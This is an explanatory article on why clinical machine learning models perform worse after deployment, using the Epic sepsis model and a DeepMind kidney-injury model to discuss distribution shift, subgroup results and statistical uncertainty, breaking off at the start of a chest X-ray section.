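# Why a deployed model can do worse than its test results: distribution shift, subgroups and reporting results by group before release

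## What a test score measures and when it stops applying

A machine learning model is a program that developers fit to past examples so that it can make predictions about new ones, such as whether a patient is falling ill or whether two photographs show the same face. Before release, the developer usually tests the model on examples kept back from the fitting and publishes the result, often as a single number. In use, the model receives data from other people, equipment and record-keeping practices. Distribution shift is the difference between this data and the data used to train and test the model. Performance may fall for everyone or mostly for one subgroup, a part of the population with a shared trait such as sex, ethnicity, language, hospital or disease type. The average score can be high even when the model performs badly for that subgroup.

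### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague. More than half of US hospitals use patient record software from Epic Systems, which also offers them a model that updates each inpatient's sepsis risk score every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic built the first version from about 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

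Epic's information sheet gave the model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, checked the model on their own patients and got 0.63. Both figures appear in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. (News reports turned the 0.63 into "right 63% of the time", which makes it sound like accuracy. It is a statement about pairs of patients.)

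The raw counts look worse than the AUC. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which funded the work, reports 38,455 hospitalizations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model gave no alert for 1,709 of those 2,552, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, was 33%. Yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. These figures imply that the false positive rate, the share of people without the condition who are wrongly flagged, was about 17%, and that only 12% of alerts were right. At that rate, clinicians examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* puts the number at 15 if the system alerts once per patient, and at 109 if clinicians respond to every repeat alert and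 look for sepsis within the next four hours. Neither account explains the difference between eight and 15.

Epic disputed all this in a statement that Jercich quotes at length in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that Michigan had picked a low decision threshold, the score above which the system flags a case, and that each hospital has to tune its own. Michigan's threshold was 6, which is within the range Epic recommended. More importantly, the objection applies only to the false alarms. The AUC depends on how the model ranks patients, not on the threshold, and a higher threshold would have pushed the sensitivity below 33%.

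Both sides also cited the same 183 patients, who had sepsis, were flagged by the model and had not received timely antibiotics. Michigan noted that they were only 7% of the sepsis cases and took this as a sign that the model added little to ordinary care, while Epic saw them as people whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Both readings are fair, and choosing between them requires judging how much of a burden about 6,000 false alarms put on the wards.

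The more basic disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In Singh's view, the two teams had measured different things, and he did not call Epic's analysis wrong. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for that view. It cites a 2023 evaluation of the original model in which Cull and colleagues defined sepsis by diagnostic codes and got 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

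Timing mattered even more. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) returned to Michigan's records for 77,582 hospitalizations and computed the AUC three times for the same model and patients. The AUC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge and 0.62 with only the scores from before a patient met the sepsis criteria. With only the scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test), it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Before that sign, the alert caught 20% of the cases.

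Kamran and colleagues call the mechanism label leakage. The original model used antibiotics as an input. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered some test or treatment before the formal criteria were met, so a high score often reflected a decision they had already made. Part of the drop occurred because a patient's record contains less information early on. To gauge this, the researchers built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its performance fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. A rough guess is therefore that more than half of the Epic model's loss came from having less information.

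In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different method (an ensemble of decision trees) and is designed to be retrained on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version was clearly better, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only scores from before clinicians first acted, the new version's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. But at the threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that used another's setting could miss far more patients than it expected.

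*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version without local retraining at three hospitals around Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when scored the usual way, with one result per hospitalization. It fell to 0.62 when each hour's prediction was scored on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The usual method takes a septic patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset and everyone else's highest score from the whole stay. This leaves out false alarms that a septic patient set off days earlier. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home quickly, which leaves less time for a false alarm. Wong and colleagues also scored single predictions and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours, so the gap need not be as wide as at Tuttle's hospitals.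 Retraining may account for some of the difference between the two studies.

Epic reported that as of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

### Training, testing and one shared distribution

A sepsis model takes in data *x* about a patient (age, pulse, laboratory results) and predicts the outcome *y*, which is 1 for sepsis and 0 for none. The distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) describes how often each combination of *x* and *y* occurs among patients. Training adjusts the model until its errors on a sample from *p* are small. A flexible enough model can do this by memorizing the sample, so small errors on the training cases are weak evidence that it will do well on new patients. Developers therefore keep some cases out of training and test the model on them. This is an internal test if those cases come from the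 same source as the training data.

The internal test works for the same reason as an opinion poll. If the held-out cases are independent draws from *p*, their average score is close to the model's true average under *p*, and the sampling error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases. But the ward where the model will run has its own frequencies, *q*(*x*, *y*), and the argument carries over only if *q* equals *p*. Adding more test cases from *p* does not remove this condition. A developer with hundreds of thousands of encounters from three health systems can estimate performance at those three to the second decimal and still have no estimate for a fourth.

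An external validation is a test on data from a place, time or population not used to build the model. Replacing *p* with a sample from elsewhere is a large improvement, but the result describes only the setting that sample came from. The four AUCs in Wong and colleagues' study were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, and a fifth hospital could not use them to predict its own. Local retraining moves *p* towards *q*. Dutta and colleagues suggest this is why the second version held up at Mass General Brigham, their own network of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, where it scored 0.89, compared with 0.84 to 0.88 in Epic's internal test.

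### Three ways for the data to move

The joint frequencies factor in two ways:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(*x* | *y*)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the risk of sepsis for a patient with record *x*, and *p*(*x* | *y*) is the distribution of records among septic (or non-septic) patients. Each kind of shift changes one factor in a product and leaves the other the same.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), while *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. The hospital admits more old people, or more people on dialysis, but a given record still implies the same risk as before. If a model predicted the right risk for every possible record, its probabilities would stay correct after the shift. Real models are accurate where training examples were plentiful and less reliable elsewhere, so they do worse when more patients have the kinds of records that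 were rare in training.

The arrival of COVID-19 is a good example, though not a pure one. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao, Lyons and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients who set off Epic's alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of the rise could come from the number of patients falling by a third. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would have reached 14% with no change in anyone's score. The rest must come from different patients, because the number of daily alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363. Kamran and colleagues mention earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well with and without COVID-19, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC might not have noticed the increase in alerts.

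Prevalence is the share of a population that has the condition the model looks for. In a prevalence shift *p*(*y*) changes and *p*(*x* | *y*) does not: there are fewer septic patients, but they look the way septic patients always did. Sensitivity, the false positive rate and the AUC are then all unchanged. What changes is the worth of an alert. With sensitivity *s*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence π, the share of alerts that are right is

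*s*π / (*s*π + *f*(1 − π))

With Michigan's 2021 figures (*s* = 0.33, *f* = 0.17, π = 0.066), 12% of alerts are true. If *s* and *f* stayed the same at a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis, only 4% of alerts would be true, or one in 26.

Calibration also gets worse. A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 10% of the patients it assigns a 10% risk go on to have the condition. After the same drop in prevalence from 6.6% to 2%, only about 3% of patients with a stated risk of 10% would develop sepsis. This is the easiest kind of shift to correct, because a hospital that knows its own prevalence can adjust the probabilities with a simple calculation.

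Prevalence rarely changes on its own, however. MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland and one of Wong and colleagues' four sites, had a sepsis rate of 1.8% among the encounters they scored, while Oregon Health & Science University had 6.4%. If prevalence were the only difference, Oregon's alerts would have been right about half the time, judging by MetroHealth's results. They were right 26% of the time, because Oregon's false positive rate was 12%, compared with 4% at MetroHealth. Hospitals with sicker patients have more sepsis and also more patients who look septic but are not. The first version of the model showed the same pattern across nine hospitals, doing worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

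The last kind is a change in *p*(*y* | *x*), often called concept shift, in which the same record now implies a different risk. Suppose one hospital gives antibiotics only on strong suspicion of infection and another gives them routinely after surgery. "Received antibiotics" is then strong evidence of infection at the first hospital but weak evidence at the second. A model fitted at the first will raise false alarms at the second about patients whose records resemble its training data. Detecting this change requires collecting outcomes, because it doesn't show up in the inputs.

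The relation between clinical variables and a diagnosis can differ between departments of the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that, at one institution, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Those percentages partly reflect the number of patients in each department, since significance is easier to reach with a larger sample. Still, white-cell counts and creatinine, which are routinely used to look for sepsis, failed to separate septic from non-septic patients in some departments, and only lactate separated them in all nine.

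Time alone can cause a mixture of all three. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a model fitted to intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010. That is a modest decline over most of a decade. Dutta and colleagues tracked Epic's second version weekly for under six months and found no drift.

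### When the definition changes and the patients do not

In all the cases above, the patients or their care changed. A test score can also change because somebody redefined *y*, the label the model's outputs are scored against, even though the patients, the records and the outputs stay the same.

Dutta and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took 198,494 encounters, let the model run silently, and marked the same scores against three definitions in official or scientific use:

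- Sepsis-3, the usual research definition and the one the model was fitted to: 5,832 cases, AUC 0.89.
- SEP-1, which Medicare uses to grade hospitals: 2,366 cases, AUC 0.94.
- The Adult Sepsis Event, a surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention: 3,881 cases, AUC 0.85.

The definition of sepsis under which the model performs best depends on the measure used. The model had its highest AUC under SEP-1, a definition it had never been fitted to. But a smaller share of its alerts were correct under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3 (6.8% against 11.4%, each at its best-balanced threshold), mostly because SEP-1 counts fewer than half as many cases.

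A label's definition also sets the time from which a warning's lead is measured, so a model can predict its label well and still warn later than clinicians would act. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a point 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the median warning came 3.4 hours before that onset. Eight vignettes are weak evidence for this comparison, and Wong and colleagues found median leads of 1.4 to 7.1 hours over clinicians' first actions among the cases the model caught.

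Differences in definition, timing and place could each explain the original fall from about 0.8 to 0.63. Changing the definition moved the second version's AUC by up to 0.09. Changing which scores count moved the first version's AUC by 0.25 at Michigan, even before taking treatment into account. With the same definition and method throughout, the first version's AUC still varied by 0.19 among Wong and colleagues' four health systems. None of these studies divides the original gap among the causes, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to distribution shift. TechTarget reports a review of outside validations up to August 2025 that found a mean AUC of 0.65 for the model, so the low figure was not peculiar to one hospital.

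### The average is a weighted sum

A model's average accuracy can fall after deployment even if the model and its accuracy within each group stay the same. Suppose 90% of test cases come from group A, where the model is right 97% of the time, and 10% come from group B, where it is right 77% of the time. The average accuracy on the test is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%. If the groups are equal in size in deployment, the average is 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 77% = 87%. It drops because group B's accuracy now makes up half of the average instead of a tenth.

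In general, if group *g* makes up a share *w* of the cases and the model's accuracy on it is *a*, overall accuracy is the sum of *w* × *a* over the groups. Write *w′* and *a′* for the same quantities in use. The change from test to field splits exactly into two sums:

Σ (*w′* − *w*) · *a* + Σ *w′* · (*a′* − *a*)

The left-hand sum is the effect of a different mix of people, and the right-hand sum is the effect of accuracy changing inside the groups. You can't separate the two effects from the average alone. The same 87% would appear if the mix stayed at 90 to 10 and accuracy in group A fell from 97% to about 88%. The two effects need different responses. Anyone with the test results by group and a rough idea of the local population can work out the mix effect before deployment. A fall inside a group happens because the world or the model's inputs have changed, and only new data from the field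 will reveal it.

Disaggregated evaluation measures performance separately for each subgroup, and the lowest subgroup accuracy is called the worst-group accuracy. In the example, it is 77% regardless of the mix of subgroups. Tuttle and colleagues' results by age are a real example. The accuracy column here is calculated from their other figures.

| Age | Hospitalizations | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Accuracy |
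|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 35% | 1% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 59% | 9% | 90% |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 67% | 32% | 68% |
| All | 31,951 | 1,049 | 62% | 12% | 87% |

Worst-group accuracy is 68%, in the oldest patients. A third of those without sepsis set off a false alarm. At a hospital where people over 69 made up half of admissions, average accuracy would be about 80%, even if accuracy within each group stayed the same.

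The table also shows how accuracy can mislead. The model has its highest accuracy and its lowest sensitivity for the under-34s. It misses two in three of their sepsis cases, but there are so few cases that missing them barely lowers the accuracy. Across all ages, a program that never raised an alert would be 97% accurate, ten percentage points better than the model. This is why medical studies rely on sensitivity, the false positive rate and the AUC, and why the worst-off group may differ for each of these measures.

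The AUC compares every positive case with every negative one, including pairs from different groups, so it is not a weighted sum over groups. Those cross-group pairs can be easy to tell apart. Dutta and colleagues' overall AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89, but it was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up 74% of all sepsis cases. The overall figure is so much higher because most of the comparisons are between an admitted patient with sepsis and someone who came to the emergency department and went home, a distinction ward staff don't need the model to make.

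Reporting results by group requires a record of which group each patient belongs to. A table of these results therefore cannot show hidden stratification, which is poor performance on a subgroup that the data do not label.

### Why small groups are poorly measured

A test gives little information about a group that is rare in it. Suppose the model makes no errors on *n* independent cases from a group. If its true error rate for that group is *e*, the chance of this result is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The largest *e* that still leaves a 5% chance solves (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05. Unless *n* is very small, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With *n* = 30, a perfect record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 10%. With *n* = 3,000, the limit is about 0.1%.

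Even a large test set can easily have an *n* of only 30 for a group's sensitivity, because only people in the group who have the condition count. MetroHealth contributed 103,818 encounters to Wong and colleagues' study. Of these, 1,200 were with Asian patients, and 30 of those involved sepsis. Even if the model had caught all 30, it could still have been missing one in ten Asian patients with sepsis. For the 2,897 white patients with sepsis in Kamran and colleagues' study, the same limit would be about 0.1%.

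Estimates from small subgroups are also imprecise when the model makes some errors. In a test of 300 people with a 10% minority, the minority's accuracy is estimated from only 30 cases. If the true accuracy is 77%, the measured figure will usually fall between 62% and 92%. If the majority's accuracy is 97%, the true gap of 20 points could then look like 5 points or 35. With 3,000 minority cases, the range narrows to between 75.5% and 78.5%. Among Tuttle and colleagues' patients under 34, 54 had sepsis, and the 35% sensitivity has a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 48%. These calculations treat the cases as independent. Repeat visits by one patient are not independent, so they make the effective sample size smaller than the number of cases.

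Picking out the worst group increases the effect of chance on the reported score. If ten groups each have 30 test cases and a true accuracy of 90%, the lowest measured accuracy will on average be about 81% purely by chance, and a different group will probably come last next time. A worst-group score therefore needs the group's size beside it, as does every row of a model card, the short standard document published with a model that gives its results by group.

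A published margin of error does not always show how uncertain a score is. Dutta and colleagues' breakdown by type of admission includes 1,397 obstetric admissions, with one case of sepsis. Under the surveillance definition, the AUC for this group is 0.04, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.05. Under Sepsis-3, again with one case, it is 0.80, with an interval of 0.78 to 0.81. Taken at face value, the model is almost perfectly wrong about obstetric patients by one definition and quite good by the other. The intervals are narrow because they are calculated by repeatedly resampling the same admissions at random, and every sample that includes a septic patient includes the same one.

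## A kidney-injury model trained on veterans, 94% of them men

DeepMind, Google's AI research company, built one of the best-known hospital prediction models from the records of veterans, only 6% of whom were women. The model predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can cause permanent damage or death. Doctors usually recognize the injury from a rise in creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. By then some of the damage is often hard to reverse, so even a day's warning would be useful.

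### The 2019 results

Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind published the model in *Nature* in 2019. They used the records of 703,782 adult patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans. Every six hours, the model estimated an inpatient's chance of developing acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours. Its AUC was 0.92. Most other published models have AUCs between 0.7 and 0.8, according to *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024). At the threshold DeepMind chose, the model predicted 55.8% of all episodes and 90% of those that led to dialysis, with two false alerts for every true one.

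Tomašev and colleagues reported that women made up 6.38% of the sample and that "model performance was lower for this demographic", a sentence quoted in Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*. In Rowe's *Google's AI firm targets kidney disease, draws critics*, a DeepMind spokeswoman says that the model caught 44.8% of women's episodes early and 56% of men's. She adds that the sample did not represent the US population and that wider use would require more representative data.

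*Using AI to give doctors a 48-hour head start on life-threatening illness* (Suleyman and King, 2019), DeepMind's public announcement, gave the result for dialysis patients but did not mention women. Vassalotti, an outside expert, told Scientific American that the small number of women and the false alerts were concerns. King replied that about half of the false alerts were for real kidney injury outside the 48-hour window.

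### How little 6% adds to an average

If women have 6% of the episodes, overall sensitivity is 0.06 × 44.8% + 0.94 × 56.0% = 55.3%, less than one point below the sensitivity for men alone. If the model missed every episode in women, overall sensitivity would still be 52.6%. At a hospital where women had half of the episodes, the original sensitivities for women and men would give an overall sensitivity of 50.4%.

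Women's real weight in the average was probably even smaller, because women are less likely than men to develop kidney injury. In a later sample of veterans that Cao describes, women were 5.7% of the patients but 3.4% (890 of 25,978) of those who developed kidney injury in hospital. With that weight, a gap of 11 points lowers the average by 0.4 points.

The same arithmetic applies to training, because standard fitting procedures minimize the average error over all cases. With a 94-to-6 split, a change that lowers men's error by one point and raises women's by ten still lowers the average. A flexible model can often fit both groups well, but women contribute so little to the average that training may still leave their error high.

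Still, the 703,782 patients included about 45,000 women. Cao lists two other published kidney-injury models that each had fewer than 24,000 patients, counting both sexes. If a shortage of women hurt DeepMind's model, either there were too few women relative to men or too few of the rarer kinds of case among them.

### A reconstruction, tested in Michigan

DeepMind did not release the model, so other hospitals could not test it directly. Cao, Zhang and colleagues built an approximation of it (*Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*, 2022). They used data from 278,813 veterans admitted to 118 VA hospitals in the year from October 2016, training on 64% of them, using 16% to decide when to stop training, and keeping 20% for an internal test. They validated the model externally on 165,359 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between 2016 and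 2020, about half of which were of women.

The reconstruction is only a rough approximation of DeepMind's model. The VA computers available to the team lacked the processors that DeepMind's neural network needs, so the team used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. DeepMind had also tried this method and got an AUC of 0.89 for any kidney injury. The reconstruction, which had fewer than half as many inputs and no billing codes, got 0.82. Its results are therefore good evidence about what can happen to models trained on these records, but only indirect evidence about DeepMind's own network.

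Doctors grade kidney injury mainly by creatinine. Stage 1 means a rise of at least 0.3 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL) or to 1.5 times the patient's baseline. Stage 2 is a doubling, and stage 3 is a tripling or a level of 4.0 mg/dL. For any injury at all, the reconstruction ranked women veterans slightly worse than men (0.79 against 0.82), and at Michigan it ranked the sexes about equally well (0.85 and 0.84). The large difference was in severe injury. These are the AUCs for stage 3 or worse, including a version of the model that the team updated with Michigan data:

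| Model | Test patients | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Veterans | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Original | Michigan | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Updated | Michigan | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Updated | Veterans | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

DeepMind had not compared AUCs by sex for the severe stages, so this gap was new information.

### Wrong probabilities and wrong order

The reconstruction also overestimated women veterans' risk of any kidney injury. Its predicted risks differed from the observed ones by an average of 0.43 percentage points in women and 0.21 points in men. Kidney injury was also less common in women: 2.0% of their six-hour periods were followed by kidney injury within 48 hours, compared with 3.6% of men's, so the average error was about a fifth of women's actual risk and 6% of men's.

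This is a calibration failure. It causes too many false alarms about women, but a hospital can fix it by scaling down their scores.

The low AUC for severe injury in women is harder to fix because the model ranks them poorly. An AUC of 0.71 means that in pairs of women where only one develops severe injury, the model gives the wrong woman the higher score 29% of the time, compared with 16% for men. Rescaling the scores doesn't change their order, so it can't improve the ranking. That would require better inputs or a model that learns a different relation between the inputs and the outcome.

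DeepMind reported sensitivity by sex at a single threshold, a measure that mixes the two problems. A well-calibrated model gives lower scores to a group at lower risk, so a smaller share of that group's true cases will usually reach a shared threshold, even if the model ranks patients equally well within each group. *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury* (2026) gives an example from another field. Its main model had an AUC of 0.78 in women and 0.77 in men, but one shared threshold caught 62% of the women's reinjuries and 93% of the men's. Giving each sex its own threshold cut the study's measure of unequal errors by 57% without retraining.

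DeepMind's lower sensitivity for women, 44.8% against 56%, could therefore be partly an effect of the threshold. Cao and colleagues suggest that the miscalibration they found may match this result, but that seems unlikely, since inflated scores should push more women over the threshold and raise their sensitivity.

### What ten more trees repaired

The team then continued training the model on about 33,000 Michigan hospitalizations, half of them of women. This added ten trees to the original 160 and stopped when more no longer helped. For severe injury, the gap between the sexes at Michigan fell from 0.06 to 0.03.

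Most of the improvement had little to do with sex. Women's AUC for severe injury rose by 0.09, but men's also rose, by 0.06, even though men made up most of the training data. For injuries of stage 2 or worse, the original model had done badly at Michigan in both sexes, with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.66, and the update raised both by 0.16. Michigan's patients and records differed from the VA's, and the ten trees adapted the model to them. Local retraining had a similar purpose in the second version of Epic's sepsis model. However, the update lowered the AUC for injuries that needed dialysis from 0.96 to 0.93.

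Among veterans, the update did not help women. Their AUC for severe injury fell from 0.71 to 0.69, and the gap between women and men grew slightly. Cao said in the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* that this had surprised the team "to some extent".

The team then checked whether differences between the patients could explain the model's worse results for women veterans. Compared with Michigan's women, women veterans were a little older, less often white (59% against 81%) and much less likely to have heart failure (6.5% against 23%). The researchers resampled Michigan's women to match the women veterans on average age and on the shares who were white, had advanced chronic kidney disease and had heart failure. In this matched group, the updated model's AUC for severe injury was 0.86, the same as for Michigan's women in general. Cao and colleagues concluded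 that the way the VA treats women was a more likely cause than the women's characteristics.

### Is it only a shortage of data?

A model may do worse on a subgroup because it saw too few examples from that group. STAT reported on X-ray models that did worse on whichever sex was rarer in their training images. Cao and colleagues argue that too few examples cannot fully explain the gap in the kidney-injury model. If it did, adding thousands of women to the training data should have helped women everywhere, but it did not help women veterans.

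The argument is flawed because the team added women from Michigan but no women veterans. If women veterans' records relate to kidney injury differently from other patients' records, the model needs more data from women veterans, which the update didn't provide. More data closes a gap when it comes from the distribution on which the model will run (*q* in the earlier notation) or from one close to it. Nobody has yet tried the obvious experiment of training the same model on several more years of women veterans' records.

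The test data also include few women who reached stage 3. There were only 94 in the whole veteran sample, so about 20 should be in the fifth used for testing. Cao's interval for the women's AUC, 0.65 to 0.77, is calculated from 88 six-hour periods as if they were independent, even though one woman can contribute up to eight of them. Basing the calculation on 20 women instead widens the interval to roughly 0.58 to 0.84, which just reaches the men's figure. The change in the gap from 0.13 to 0.14 after the update is far too small to interpret. The original gap of 0.06 at Michigan is well supported, because that test included about 700 hospitalizations of women with severe injury. So a model trained on VA records did rank women's risk less accurately, but the claim that the gap persists among veterans is based on about 20 patients. Cao and colleagues call their evidence "definitive", though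 they mention the low number of events as a possible source of error.

The results by race are a better argument against the shortage explanation. Patients whose recorded race was neither white, Black nor unknown made up about 8% of the veterans, not much more than women did. Yet the original model ranked them by risk of severe injury more accurately than it ranked white patients, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.82. It also did slightly better on Black patients, a fifth of the sample, than on white patients. DeepMind's spokeswoman had reported the same pattern in 2019 (60.4% of Black patients' episodes caught early, against 54.1% for everyone else). Being a small share of the data does not in itself make a group's results bad, but it matters more when the group differs from the majority in ways that affect the prediction.

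### Other ways for women to differ

Kidney injury may arise from a different mix of causes in women. Neugarten, Golestaneh and Kolhe (2018), in *Sex differences in acute kidney injury requiring dialysis*, note that risk models have counted female sex as a risk factor for kidney injury after heart surgery, certain antibiotics and the contrast dye used in scans. Yet the meta-analysis *Female sex reduces the risk of hospital-associated acute kidney injury* finds that among hospital patients in general, women have a lower risk than men. If women's cases more often follow surgery or a drug, warning signs that a model learned from men may fit women less well. But these papers compare how often men and women develop kidney injury, and different rates do not prove that the early signs differ.

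A more concrete possible cause is how kidney injury is measured. Women on average have less muscle and so less creatinine. A rise of 0.3 mg/dL puts a patient of either sex in stage 1, but it is a 43% increase for a woman with a baseline of 0.7 mg/dL and a 27% increase for a man with a baseline of 1.1. She must lose proportionally more kidney function to get the same diagnosis. *Sex bias in prediction and diagnosis* (2024) reports that the fixed 0.3 rule identifies men considerably sooner than a percentage rule would. *Laboratory Diagnostic of Acute Kidney Injury and Its Progression* (2023), based on 7,592 cases in Leipzig, warns that women and old people risk a late or missed diagnosis for this reason. Missed diagnoses also distort the model's test results, because if the model correctly warns about a woman whose injury never meets the creatinine rule, the warning counts as a false alarm.

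Biology and creatinine rules are the same in Michigan, however. They could explain some of the gap there, but not why the gap among veterans was twice as large with the original model and more than four times as large with the updated one. If that difference is real, its cause must be specific to women at the VA.

Cao and colleagues' proposed explanation, differences in care, is plausible because many of the model's inputs record what clinicians chose to do, such as the drugs they gave and the number of times they ordered each laboratory test in a six-hour period. If VA clinicians order tests for women on different grounds than for men, the same count means something different for women, much as antibiotics did in the sepsis model. But the team had no direct evidence about how the VA treats women. They reached this explanation by ruling out others, and the matching covered only four characteristics.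 It also matched average age but not the spread of ages, which was wider among the Michigan women.

Age may also explain some of the difference in the model's results between women and men. Women veterans in the sample were 58 on average, about ten years younger than the veterans as a whole, and Cao reports results by sex and by race but not by age. Results also varied across VA hospitals, with AUCs for any kidney injury from 0.62 to 0.99, although some of that spread is chance at small sites.

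### Sex gaps in later models

The *Nature* study of veterans remains a standard warning in the field. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a review from October 2026, cites its 93.6% male sample and weaker results in women as a reason for caution about high AUCs. Recent models do not consistently perform worse for women, though. *Clinical risk prediction models for worsening heart failure events and all-cause mortality* (2026) describes a model that predicts death in people with chronic kidney disease and ranks risk more accurately among women (AUC 0.89) than among men (AUC 0.85).

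Two 2026 studies of kidney injury report no important difference between the sexes, but both conclude slightly more than their figures support. *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification* gives AUCs of 0.85 for men and 0.82 for women with sepsis, and treats the lack of a statistically significant difference as a sign of stability. That gap is larger than the one for any kidney injury among Cao's veterans, and the study was too small to rule out a real difference of that size. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* reports AUCs of about 0.82 to 0.84 in both sexes and infers that the model does not systematically overestimate women's risk. The AUC cannot show that, because it does not measure calibration.

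The closest parallel is *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (2025), which used a sample that was 92% male. With administrative data alone, one of its models had an AUC of 0.57 in men and 0.49 in women, which for women is no better than guessing. Adding information about patients' social circumstances and behavior, with no extra patients, raised the AUCs to 0.59 and 0.53. This narrowed the gap between men and women only slightly, from 0.08 to 0.06.

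### What the 2019 breakdown let readers predict

Readers in 2019 could use DeepMind's separate sensitivities for men and women to predict that overall sensitivity would fall to about 50% at a hospital where women had half of the episodes. They also had good reason to expect a model trained on these records to perform worse for women elsewhere. The reconstructed model did perform worse for women at Michigan when predicting severe injury. But DeepMind's figures by sex were for any kidney injury, and for that outcome the model ranked patients by risk about as well for women as for men at Michigan.

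The reconstruction's biggest failure outside the VA was a drop in AUC for stage 2 or worse kidney injury, from 0.77 among veterans to 0.66 at Michigan. The drop affected women and men alike, so no table of VA results by sex could have revealed it. The reconstruction is also the only version that anyone has tested this way. When the reconstruction's results came out in 2022, the VA said it was still studying which models might suit which uses, according to Fierce Biotech. Cao's thesis two years later describes the DeepMind model as still not in use there. Without a deployment, there is no failure in the field to compare with the 2019 warning, so this case is not a full example of an anticipated failure.

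## Chest X-ray classifiers moved between hospitals

The reconstructed kidney-injury model did worse at Michigan in both sexes, and the reasons are hard to trace through hospital records. Failures of chest X-ray models are easier to investigate because several hospitals have released large collections of images. Researchers can train a model on one hospital's images, test it on another's and look at the images it gets wrong.

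### Recognizing the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used a third collection, from Indiana University, only for external validation. These are the AUCs on images that the models had not seen in training:

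| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, mixed | Tested on Indiana |
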